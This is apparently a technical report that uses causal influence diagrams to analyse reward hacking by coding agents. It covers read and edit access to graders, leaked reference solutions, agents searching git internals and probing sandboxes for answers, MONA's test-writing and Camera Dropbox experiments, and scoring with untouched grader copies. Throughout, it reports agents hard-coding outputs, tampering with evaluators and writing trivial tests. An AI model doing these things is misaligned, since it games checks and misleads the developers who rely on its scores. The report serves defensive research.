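VoI(X)  =  max_π E[𝒰 | link X ⇢ A]  −  max_π E[𝒰 | no link X ⇢ A]
```

In an example from van Merwijk and colleagues, X is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 for naming its value and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin earns 1, and an agent that doesn't earns 0.5 on average, so the value of information is 0.5.

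Everitt and colleagues prove a graphical test for diagrams with one decision. It covers only variables that the decision cannot affect, which is another reason to split the grader by time. A graph allows X to have value, for some choice of probabilities, if and only if an open path connects X to a utility node downstream of the decision. The path may run against the arrows. Whether it is open depends on what the agent already knows, meaning its own decision and everything else it observes:

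- Where the path runs straight through a node (→ Z →) or both arrows point away from it (← Z →), the node blocks the path if the agent knows Z.
- Where both arrows point into a node (→ Z ←), the node blocks the path unless the agent knows Z or something downstream of it.

The visible tests and their expected outputs are part of Θ^R_1, which has a path to the score through Θ^R_2. The agent doesn't know Θ^R_2 when it acts, so this path is open, and reading the tests and outputs can have value even if the agent can't change anything.

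A leaked reference solution G is different because it has no arrow to the score. The tests run the agent's program and never look at G. It is informative only because the solution and the tests both reflect the intended behavior, I:

```
G ← I → Θ^R_1 → Θ^R_2 → R
```

This path is open as long as the agent has not seen the tests. Once it knows all of Θ^R_1, the path is blocked, and the reference solution has no further value. Hiding the tests therefore makes a leaked solution more useful to the agent. Repository-level training tasks usually hide the tests, and their reference solutions are often public.

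Like the token diagram, the criterion ignores limits on computation. It therefore assigns no value of information to the reference answer for a fully specified programming puzzle, because the puzzle already determines the answer, even though a real model would benefit from seeing it.

The test also applies to variables the agent is not supposed to see. Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest two ways to read a positive result for such a variable. The agent may infer it from what it does observe or, if the diagram only approximates reality, find a way to look, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

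*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 60 environments that returned some form of the reference to the model. One of them, SWE-rebench V2, responded to every failed submission by listing the hidden tests by name and whether each had passed. This creates a path Θ^R_1 → O ⇢ A, where O is the feedback. The environments now report only correctness, scores and counts. The arrow from Θ^R_1 to O remains, because a count also depends on the hidden tests, but it carries much less information. Other environments stored the hidden tests where the agent could find them. They now copy the tests in at submission and delete them afterwards.

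### An example with numbers

Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests with probability 0.6. An agent that has read the tests can hard-code the answers and pass with probability 0.95. An agent that edits the grader always passes. An honest program that passes the original tests solves the task, while a hard-coded program never does. The agent has time for only one approach per episode.

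| Arrows present | Best approach | Expected reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| read only | hard-coding | 0.95 | 0 |
| edit only | editing | 1 | 0 to 0.60 |
| both | editing | 1 | 0 to 0.60 |

The bottom two rows give a range because the score no longer depends on the program once the agent has edited the grader. An optimal agent may still write an honest program, or it may write nothing. Even a small penalty for long episodes would bring the true success rate down to 0.

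Reading the grader raises the average reward by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 when the agent cannot edit it, and by nothing when it can, although the graph permits a gain in both cases. Editing adds 0.40 for an agent that cannot read the grader and only 0.05 for one that can, so the two are substitutes. If a developer makes the tests read-only, the edits will stop and the average reward will fall slightly, from 1 to 0.95, while the true success rate is 0.

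The result is less stark if the agent has time for two approaches and can run the visible tests. Its best policy with read access is then to try honestly and hard-code only after a failure. If hard-coding works equally well on the tasks it failed, the expected reward is:

```
0.6 + 0.4 · 0.95  =  0.98
```

The true success rate stays at 0.6, but hard-coded programs now account for 0.38 of the 0.98, and the update reinforces them as much as it does the correct ones.

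Suppose the reward instead comes from held-out tests, which a hard-coded program passes with probability 0.1. If the agent's edits cannot reach the run of these tests, an honest attempt is the best single approach in all four rows, and both the expected reward and the true success rate are 0.60. Reading the visible tests has lost its value. There are two gaps, however:

- On a task where an honest attempt passes less than 10% of the time, hard-coding is still the better choice. An agent with time for both approaches also gains a little by hard-coding after a failure, since 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.64.
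- If the held-out tests run with libraries or a test runner that the agent has altered, editing still passes every time. Held-out tests remove the value of reading and do nothing about an edit path.

The example also assumes that reading doesn't help honest work, which is usually false. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared three levels of access to the tests on its impossible versions of repository tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored legitimate performance and stopped the agents from modifying tests. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by modifying tests. Agents could still cheat by special-casing, which depends on the read link, or by redefining comparison operators, since neither changes a test file.

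### Four regimes, four graphs

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) varied the two kinds of access separately in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents work on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images (CIFAR-10) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The workspace holds a training script, an evaluation script and the data, including held-out test data. The agent proposes changes to the files, and the system applies them, trains the model and evaluates it. Evaluator tampering means changing how the workspace computes or reports the score. Leakage means that training reads held-out test data or labels.

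The benchmark has four regimes. The regimes that protect the evaluator compute the score with a clean copy of the evaluation script kept outside the workspace. The agent can still edit the script in its workspace, but the edits don't affect the score, so the arrow Θ^R_2 → R is removed. The regimes that protect the data block any attempt to read the held-out files during training.

Leakage differs from an agent reading a test file in that the held-out data goes into the training script, which the agent wrote, and does not have to appear in the agent's context. Strictly, the arrow is Θ^R_1 → S, where S is the trained model, and the agent's choice of script determines whether S uses Θ^R_1. No path runs from the agent through Θ^R_1 in either case, and the two are equivalent if the script is treated as part of the agent's policy.

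Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that attempted both kinds of compromise, in 120 episodes per regime and model. The results were the same for both models:

| Regime | Arrows present | Evaluator tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | both | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | read only | 0% | 100% |
| train_deny | edit only | 100% | 0% |
| full_locked | neither | 0% | 0% |

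The four graphs predict this pattern, and each protection had no effect on the other kind of attack. The two models' identical results are unsurprising because the script decided what to attempt, so the experiment tests the regimes rather than the models.

The second set of runs had no attack script. Two agent designs, called naive and instruction, were prompted to improve the metric, with no mention of tampering. They ran 240 episodes per regime and model. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes, and the logs recorded no leakage attempts. Tampering succeeded in the two regimes that score with the workspace's own evaluator and failed in the other two. In the numerical example too, an agent with both the reading and editing arrows edits the grader and has no use for reading it.

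A rate of one half is very high, but there are reasons not to generalize from it. The models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found much lower exploit rates, between 0% and 13.9% across 13 frontier models, though it used different tasks, which have multiple steps and offer shortcuts such as tampering with evaluation functions.

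The definition of an attempt is also broad, covering any episode in which the agent proposes a change to the evaluation script or otherwise changes how the workspace computes or reports the score. A weak model that rewrites whichever file it sees would meet this definition without any plan to raise the score. According to Atinafu and Cohen, though, reported scores were often well above the trusted ones where the evaluator was editable.

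The reported rate of 0.5 is also suspicious. Each agent design contributed 120 of the 240 episodes, so the rate would be 0.5 if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen do not report the designs separately. If every episode were an independent coin flip, exactly 120 attempts in 240 would occur about 5% of the time, and the same rate appears for both models. The abstract gives the rate as approximately 50%, so rounding may hide some variation. Still, the number probably reflects a prompt or an agent design more than how often models tamper.

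Full locking increased the median running time by about 2% when the agent changed nothing, and locking the evaluator increased it by about 25–31% with the unscripted agents.

### Searching for the reference solution

Atinafu and Cohen's small models never tried the read route, as far as the logs show, but larger models often do. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Yuntao Gui studied whether agents try to recover the published fix for a software issue instead of working it out. The 20 tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui chose tasks whose rewards varied over repeated runs, because a task that a model sometimes solves is at the edge of its ability. Eight models ran each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

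In this sandbox there was nothing to find. The network was blocked, the agents could read files but not change them, and Gui had removed all later commits from the project's history. In the diagram, both arrows are missing, so the study counts attempts to use a link that does not exist and cannot say how often such attempts would succeed. Gui sorts them by how far they go beyond ordinary engineering:

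| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| low | looks for later versions of the project through normal version control, or online |
| high | searches the version-control system's internal storage for commits that nothing refers to any more |
| critical | leaves the project and searches the rest of the disk, or probes the sandbox's boundaries |

Browsing the full history with a routine command counts as honest, even if it reveals later commits. Recalling the fix from training data also counts as honest. That recall is a read link from the reference solution, through the weights, to the model's actions, and sandboxing cannot remove it.

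Nearly every model made attempts, and 18 of the 20 tasks drew at least one. The other two tasks involved a malformed email address in a copyright notice and a missing file-type label. Of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine and Kimi K2.7 on one. Kimi's one task was a build failure where every model inspected the installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary work for such a task. It was also the only one of the 20 tasks where Claude Opus 4.8 was counted as making an attempt.

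Some other hits may also be ordinary work. Listing the installed headers and libraries falls in the critical tier, but an engineer on a C project might do it for legitimate reasons. The counts are therefore better evidence that models differ than of how often any one model cheats. The transcripts are clearer evidence. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it, so the fix might still be in the copy. It searched several places for the fix, then gave up and wrote its own plan.

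Gui interprets the behavior as a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answer. Such environments exist. In about a fifth of the MiMo coding tasks that *Avalon-M1* examined (519 of 2,698), the finished implementation was still on the project's main branch. But the study doesn't compare models trained with and without such leaks. An agent that doesn't know whether the link exists might also try it because trying takes little effort and the agent knows how people build benchmarks.

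The link is hard to remove because the reference solution reaches the agent through many nodes, and deleting one of them leaves the value of the information unchanged. *AuraForge* (2026) tested 26 combinations of agent and model on security tasks whose environments kept the project's history and allowed network access. The prompt forbade retrieving the reference implementation, but agents still recovered it, in some cases from copies of the package installed on the same machine. Hiding only the commits with the solution failed because agents used the remaining history, so the environments now provide each project as a single commit. After a similar cleanup in *Avalon-M1*, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the published fix from the internet.

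Some of these nodes also carry information that honest work needs. The protocol in *One to More, More to One* (2026) keeps version tags from before the task, since some projects compute their version number from them. It treats the two arrows separately. It counters what it calls verifier exploitation by applying the agent's changes in a fresh environment with tests the agent never touched. It counters solution leakage by removing history from after the task and giving a score of zero to any episode in which the agent demonstrably retrieved the answer.

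### Testing whether an arrow exists

All of these diagrams rest on claims about what an agent can reach, and a developer can test some of those claims. File-access logs record reads. A change in a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, reveals an edit. A trusted second score shows whether an edit affected the reward.

A hash that changes during an episode shows that the arrow A → Θ^R_2 exists, but not that the edit reaches the score. *FrogNano* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for judging episodes. Its system overwrites the test files in the hidden test patch, so an edit to one of them may show intent, but only edits to other test files can change the score. Hashes also cover only the files that someone thought to fingerprint. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior-level engineering skills in coding agents, checks the grader program against its official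 release. It also flags altered system packages, a reward file that exists before grading, and a starting commit dated after the container started, each of which covers a different node through which an agent could influence the score.

A second score must be chosen to match the arrow. With the invented numbers from before, and an agent that edits the grader and writes no working program, three possible graders give these pass rates:

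| Approach | Workspace grader | Original grader, restored | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| hard-coding | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| editing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the original grader exposes the agent's edit but not the hard-coding, because the agent has already read the restored tests. Only new tests expose the hard-coding. Similarly, in the *RewardHackingAgents* regime that locks the evaluator but leaves the data readable, a model trained on the test data gets the same high score from the clean evaluator. Held-out tests also have limits, and Gabor and colleagues found that these tests added little to what a language-model judge already detected in unambiguous cases.

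The reported and trusted scores can also differ without tampering or leakage. In Atinafu and Cohen's control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen therefore count a mismatch as compromise only if the logs or hashes also show tampering or leakage. With this rule, the control runs produced no false alarms.

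A log that shows no attempts is much weaker evidence than a log that shows one. The arrow may be missing, the agent may not use it, or the agent may use it in a way the log misses. Atinafu and Cohen note that their log can miss reads by subprocesses, which are programs that the training script starts. Zero attempts in 240 independent episodes would put the rate below about 1.25% with 95% confidence, but the episodes are hardly independent if an agent design behaves the same way every time. Even a perfect log describes only the policy that produced it, and reinforcement learning changes that policy. In the LeetCode experiment, hacks were rare before training and soon outnumbered correct answers.

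An arrow in a causal diagram is a claim about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, so the natural test is to make it act that way, as scripted attacks do. The unscripted agents left no trace of the read link in any regime, but the script showed that the link was open in two of them. A failed script shows only that the routes it tried are closed. Ruling out other routes depends on the design, for instance on running the tests on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

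Developers can also remove a suspected link and see whether performance drops, which approximates the difference that defines the value of information. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of these benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate documentation on the same site, and the models may have found some answers elsewhere. The experiment shows that the link mattered, but the 15% is only a rough measure of how much the models cheated.

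## Tests the agent writes and rewards that arrive later

Sometimes writing the tests is part of the assignment. A developer who has no reliable way to check solutions may ask the agent to turn a problem description into tests, and then to write code that those tests score. A ban on test edits, which suits many repository tasks, would forbid this job outright. Let A1 be the writing of the tests, A2 the writing of the code and Θ^R_2 the finished tests. A diagram constructed from the 2021 definitions then has these arrows:

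```
X ⇢ A1,   A1 → Θ^R_2
Θ^R_2 → R_1              (a rating of the tests)
X, Θ^R_2 ⇢ A2
Θ^R_2, A2 → R_2          (the tests score the code)
```

The gridworld agent flips its reward parameters along the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2. When an agent writes tests, the developer wants it to act along this same path, so the intended-RF conditions have to separate good uses of the path from bad ones. If the only condition is that every test must be correct, a suite that repeats one easy case ten times does not count as tampering. The same suite does count as tampering if the tests must also cover the problem. The stricter condition is better, but checking coverage takes much of the judgment that the developer lacked in the first place.

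### Credit for the second reward

Whether the agent gains from weak tests depends on which rewards the training algorithm credits to A1. Suppose a rater gives a thorough suite 0.9 and a weak one 0.8, and this rating counts a tenth as much as the code's score. The agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the weak ones:

| Tests | R_1 (weighted) | R_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
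| weak | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

An agent that gets credit for the sum should write weak tests, and one that gets credit for R_1 alone should write thorough ones. Weak tests raise the code's score in both cases. The difference lies in the update for A1, where b is again a baseline:

```
credit for both rewards:   ∇ log π(A1) · (R_1 + R_2 − b)
credit for R_1 only:       ∇ log π(A1) · (R_1 − b)
```

In the diagram, every arrow stays where it was, but under the second rule R_2 is no longer a utility node for A1.

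Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this change and published influence diagrams for it. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The myopic part credits each action only with the reward for that step. This alone would give the agent little reason to prepare for later steps, so an overseer, which can be a person or a model, adds an approval reward. It estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. At step i the two kinds of agent maximize:

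```
ordinary RL:   r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]
MONA:          r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)
```

The factor γ discounts later rewards, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval. The approval must not depend on observing what the action led to.

In both published diagrams an action a_i leads to a state s_i, which leads to the next state and so on. (In the formulas, by contrast, s_i is the state in which the agent acts.) Every reward from step i onward is a utility node for the ordinary agent, while only r^I_i and r^A_i are utility nodes for the MONA agent. Theorem 3.1 holds that a MONA agent taking action a_i has an instrumental control incentive on s_i, r^I_i and r^A_i but on no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all states and rewards from step i to the end. The proof lists the directed paths to utility nodes:

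```
ordinary RL:   a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j      for every j ≥ i
MONA:          a_i → s_i → r^I_i
               a_i → s_i → r^A_i
```

Every state and reward from step i onward lies on one of the ordinary agent's paths, so the criterion permits an incentive on each of them. The MONA agent's action also affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to r^I_i or r^A_i, and the later rewards are not utility nodes for a_i. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive on anything after s_i except r^I_i and r^A_i.

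The word "has" in the theorem is too strong, because the criterion shows only that the incentives are possible. The theorem also assumes that the agent's later actions follow fixed policies.

In the test-writing task, s_1 contains the tests. Under MONA, the agent can therefore still have an incentive to influence the reward function, through the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → R_1. It gains from writing tests that the rater likes, but no longer from writing tests that make it easy for the code to score well later.

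### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods on short Python problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty held-out tests. The agent first wrote ten tests of its own, then wrote the code, and received a reward after each step.

A frozen copy of the same model rated the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The average score, with small adjustments for format, counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The code reward was the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. For typical answers this length penalty ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, though Farquhar and colleagues call it small. A penalty of 1.0 cancels a perfect pass rate. Weak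 tests could therefore raise the code reward both by making the tests easier to pass and by allowing shorter code.

The prompts also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Gemini already solved such problems well, so training would have had little to improve without this instruction. Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning also leads to weak tests without the instruction, but they believe the prompt subtly affects what the model tries.

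Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in the credit they gave the test-writing step. Over ten random seeds each, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on the held-out tests. The paper plots these results but gives no table of final scores.

The tests changed before a problem was clear in the reward curves. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing reasonable code. When the task was to capitalize the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it checked ten times that a sorted list stays the same, and its program returned the input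 unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

### Why the ratings matter

The rating rules do not explain why the MONA agent wrote varied tests. Ten copies of one correct test would earn full marks, while a varied suite of ten with two wrong expected outputs would earn (8 + 2 · 0.3)/10 = 0.86. The MONA agent's more ambitious tests did contain such mistakes. Taken literally, the rules favor trivial tests even if the agent gets no credit for the code.

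Filan (2025) raised a similar doubt in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the rating model was probably also biased toward fuller test suites, although it was instructed to judge correctness. He and his colleagues had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He expected that even then the agent would not start writing trivial tests, because the starting model did not tend to write them and nothing would push it to. Filan objected that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

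*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supports Filan with an experiment that trained one model to write code and another to write tests. In one variant, the test writer's reward was the share of its tests that a program found valid against a reference solution, regardless of how the code performed. It converged on trivial tests. The base model was small (1.5 billion parameters) and the rater was a program, so the result may not carry over to Gemini and its more generous notion of quality. Still, it shows that a short credit horizon does not by itself produce good tests. The short horizon removes the gain from an easy R_2, but R_1 must also be higher for good tests.

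The main version of *Code-A1* keeps the path to the code's score and reverses its sign. When the system has no stored failures for a problem, the test writer's reward is:

```
α · (share of valid tests) + (1 − α) · (1 − pass rate of the code)
```

The path criterion ignores the sign of an effect, so it permits an incentive on the pass rate whether the test writer gains from passes or from failures. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5. Training became unstable when α was 0. Their system lets the test writer read the code before attacking it, which would be dangerous if one model earned both rewards. Without this access, the score on one coding benchmark fell from 72.7 to 68.7.

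The smallest model averaged 56.95 across three benchmarks, compared with 56.23 after training on human-written tests, a modest gain. The method also needs a reference solution for every training problem. MONA's test-writing task models cases where the developer has no such solution.

A third option is to take the tests from a model that has finished training. The diagram then has no arrow from the coder's actions to the tests, as with a frozen reward model. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2025 experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter coder, trained with tests from a 4-billion-parameter test writer, made gains comparable to those from training with ground-truth labels.

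### A blocked camera and longer horizons

With only two steps, an action either gets credit for the next reward or does not. Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld, Camera Dropbox, to study intermediate horizons. The agent pushes boxes into a hole in the corner of a four-by-four grid, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their intended reward subtracts 1 for each further box. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

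This is a case of RF-input tampering, along a path that can be written as follows:

```
A1 → Θ^O_2 → O_3 → episode continues → R_4
```

The camera provides input to the rule that ends the episode, not to the reward formula, so the label fits only if that rule counts as part of the reward function. That seems reasonable, since the rule determines how many boxes can earn reward. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for a hundred steps, and an episode lasts at most fifty, so the penalty never outweighs the gain from the trick for an agent credited with the whole episode's reward.

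An agent with a horizon of M steps gets credit for rewards within that window, plus approval. The path from blocking the camera to the second box therefore counts only if the window is long enough to contain both. Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from a policy that solves the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. Three patterns emerged:

- With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.
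- Noisier approval required a longer horizon for good performance, but even with heavy noise some horizon gave strong results without hacking.
- When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe.

An agent with a short horizon can still exploit the blocked camera. It may reach that state by accident, or because the step toward it is rewarded for some other reason, and then it needs to look ahead only a few steps. A longer horizon also does not always increase return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which a one-step agent gets a return of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91.

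They also trained neural-network policies, starting some of them from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior, so it can work even when the agent has already learned to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data released with the neural-network experiment. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, not an independent retraining, although Heath did rerun the simpler tabular version.

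Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers, one for intended behavior and one for hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best calibrated version never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The hacking classifier also needs examples already identified as hacks, while MONA's main attraction is that the overseer need not recognize them. This work did not include the test-writing task.

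### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection relies on r^A_i having no parents beyond s_i. In another two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the episode after the agent's first action, and used the resulting reward as approval. Multi-step hacking came back. The frozen model could not learn to cooperate, but the agent learned to word its first output so that the frozen model made the choice that earned the undeserved reward. The approval had opened a path:

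```
a_i → s_i → frozen model's action → outcome → r^A_i
```

Because r^A_i is a utility node for a_i, the criterion again permits an incentive on the outcome. The same would happen in the test-writing task if a developer approved test suites based on how well a frozen coder scored on them. The agent would then earn reward for weak tests within a single step, through the path A1 → Θ^R_2 → pass rate → R_1.

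In the extreme case, the approval equals the expected future reward under the agent's own policy. Substituting it for r^A turns the MONA objective into the ordinary one and restores every path. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to construct the approval, from this extreme to one where the overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. For most uses they prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be, without seeing what the agent does next.

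Approval can also depend on the outcome through predictions. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a trick will earn a high reward and bid up its forecast, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing why it scores well. Filan described the dangerous case as an approver who can foresee the high reward but not the bad way of getting it. An approver who foresees both or neither is safe. Lindner thought the dangerous case was less likely than the other two when a person simply thinks about the action, but agreed that it could arise with a prediction market.

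### Single-step hacks and lost capability

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In the test-writing task, the agent can write thorough tests and then write code that returns the expected output for each one. This path, A2 → R_2, is intact under both methods. Lindner told Filan that such programs appeared in the experiments and that the length penalty was meant to discourage them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are easier to detect, and they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The agent can also gain by misleading whoever gives the approval.

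The method may also reduce performance. An agent cannot learn even an excellent strategy from later rewards if the overseer fails to see its merit. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later thought it brilliant. Filan doubts the example is so clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and judging a move is easier than finding it.

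Farquhar and colleagues prove that how much performance MONA gives up depends on the approval reward, r^A. If r^A is the expected future reward under an expert's policy, perfect MONA optimization does at least as well as the expert, and if the expert's policy is optimal, so is the result. These choices of r^A assume a trustworthy reward, which the test-writing task lacks. In 2025 they judged that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

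## Whether the independence assumptions hold when the grader is a file

MONA limits which rewards count toward an action. Current-RF optimization keeps all the rewards and changes the function that computes them. At step k, the agent replaces its usual objective with another:

```
usual:        Σ_t R(S_t; Θ^R_t)
current-RF:   Σ_t R(S_t; Θ^R_k)        (t from k+1 to the end)
```

The agent cannot change Θ^R_k, because its value is set before the agent acts. Trainers follow a similar rule when they grade an episode with an untouched copy of the original tests. Whether the tampering paper's guarantees carry over depends on three assumptions, which are harder to satisfy when the grader is a file.

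### Two claims and three missing arrows

Since the reward function can change, the agent at step 2 may optimize something different from the agent at step 1. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent, like the one that avoided the user in the gridworld, plans for the change, and a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would not happen. The paper makes one claim about each:

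- **Claim 2.** If the implemented reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for it is to preserve it.
- **Claim 3.** If the implemented reward function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it.

The agent can change the function and still "preserve" it, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new version is also optimal under the old one. Reformatting a test file would therefore count as preserving it.

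Each assumption says that certain arrows are missing. Writing R^k_t for the reward at step t as the function from step k computes it, the arrows and the paths they would open are:

```
assumption       missing arrow               path if the arrow exists
private          Θ^R_t → S_t'                A1 → Θ^R_2 → S3 → R^1_3
uninformative    Θ^R_* → S_t                 Θ^R_2 ← Θ^R_* → S3 → R^1_3
state-based      Θ^R_t → R^k_t   (k ≠ t)     A1 → Θ^R_2 → R^1_2
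```

The middle path, which does not start at A1, makes the reward function a source of information about future states, so an agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts. Altering it helps only if a later action uses that information. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see later reward functions, so Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption.

Within an episode, language models are closer to Claim 2, because policy-gradient updates train the model on the calls it actually makes later, and those calls read the test files as they are at that point. All three assumptions therefore matter.

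### Scoring with an untouched copy

Suppose the grader files change during the two-call episode from Θ^R_1 to Θ^R_2 and then Θ^R_3. Three scoring rules give the calls these rewards:

```
                   A1 earns          A2 earns
no restoring       R(S3; Θ^R_3)      R(S3; Θ^R_3)
current-RF         R(S3; Θ^R_1)      R(S3; Θ^R_2)
untouched copy     R(S3; Θ^R_1)      R(S3; Θ^R_1)
```

For the first call, scoring with an untouched copy of the grader is the same as current-reward-function (current-RF) optimization. Both rules remove the diagram's arrow from the edited grader to the score, which is why tampering stopped succeeding when Atinafu and Cohen locked the evaluator.

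The rules differ for the second call. If the untouched copy of the grader scores both calls, they have the same objective, so the model has no incentive in the first call to protect the grader from a change that would redirect the second. However, a legitimate correction during the episode also has no effect. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent scored throughout by its initial reward function would gather rocks even after visiting the user, while a TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds. Developers usually repair graders between training rounds, and updates do not credit an episode with scores from later rounds. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to resist corrections made between rounds, much as in Claim 3.

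A larger difference concerns how the original function survives until scoring. No action can change what the test files contained at the start, but the trainer needs a stored copy, C, which exists throughout the episode:

```
Θ^R_1 → C → R
```

An arrow from the agent's actions to C, or to the step that restores the tests, would bring back the incentive to tamper. If the trainer restores tests by overwriting files in the agent's container, the result can depend on the file permissions the agent left behind. *What Broke & Why* describes training runs whose logs showed agents trying to change the attribute that makes a file immutable. The paper recommends filtering such commands because they can break the environment or game the test setup.

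Everitt and colleagues argue for design principles such as current-RF optimization partly because they do not expect isolation of the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable. When the grader consists of files, current-RF optimization works only as long as C is isolated, so it has the weakness it was meant to avoid.

The copy can also be incomplete. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes that graders which download packages when they run depend on outside repositories that can change. In the diagram, the repository has an arrow into Θ^R. The agent normally cannot influence the repository, so this creates no incentive, but the scoring function may differ from the original even though nobody touched the test files. Some developers build the dependencies into the task's container image. Others keep the network open because some Go projects fetch modules while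 their tests run. The paper suggests validating such designs by checking that the reference fix still passes and an empty change still fails. This catches a broken grader, but because it tests only two programs, it could miss a new library version that makes the tests accept a different wrong program.

### The assumptions in four setups

The table applies the 2021 assumptions to four ways of producing the reward. The classification is this report's own, based on the definitions. Where an assumption fails, the claims in its column heading no longer follow.

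| Setup | Private (Claims 2 and 3) | Uninformative (Claim 2) | State-based (Claims 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model scoring one response | Holds: the weights produce only a score | Holds: no further state follows the response | Holds: the score depends on the prompt, the response and fixed weights |
| Language-model judge | Depends: fails if its comments reach the agent during the episode | Depends: fails if the agent sees criteria that contain facts about the code, such as a reference solution | Depends: fails if the judge reads a transcript that displays the workspace tests |
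| Tests run in the workspace | Fails if the agent acts after a test run, because runs write files and print results | Fails for an agent that has read only part of the code | Has no meaning until the analyst separates the tests from the rest of the workspace |
| Verifier outside the workspace | Depends: fails if a tool returns scores during the episode | Depends: fails if scores or logs reveal how the code behaves | Depends: holds if the copied files leave out the workspace tests |

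A failed independence assumption gives the agent an incentive to change the grader only if the agent can change it. A frozen reward model or an outside verifier normally has no incoming arrow from the agent's actions, so the path criterion rules out the incentive whether or not either assumption holds. The assumptions matter most when the tests are in the agent's workspace or the grader is imperfectly isolated.

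#### Test runs that write files

Tests can leave behind caches, logs, temporary data and running processes. In a setup described in its documentation, Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks in containers, copies the tests into the container and runs them from the working directory. The reward file and the verifier's logs also go into the container's file system.

Files added after the agent's last action cannot affect the episode. *RRSI* (2026) describes this arrangement for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Hidden tests run once the agent has stopped, and the evaluators rebuild the containers between the setups they compare.

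But agents also run visible tests while they work. Suppose one of the test fixtures generates a data file, and the program loads that file:

```
A1 → fixture → data file → program's output → R
```

The trainer restores the fixture before scoring but not the data file, which belongs to the program. An edit to the data file can therefore change the score even though the original tests do the scoring. Some of these edits are legitimate, for example when a fix requires new sample data, so a designer cannot simply forbid them.

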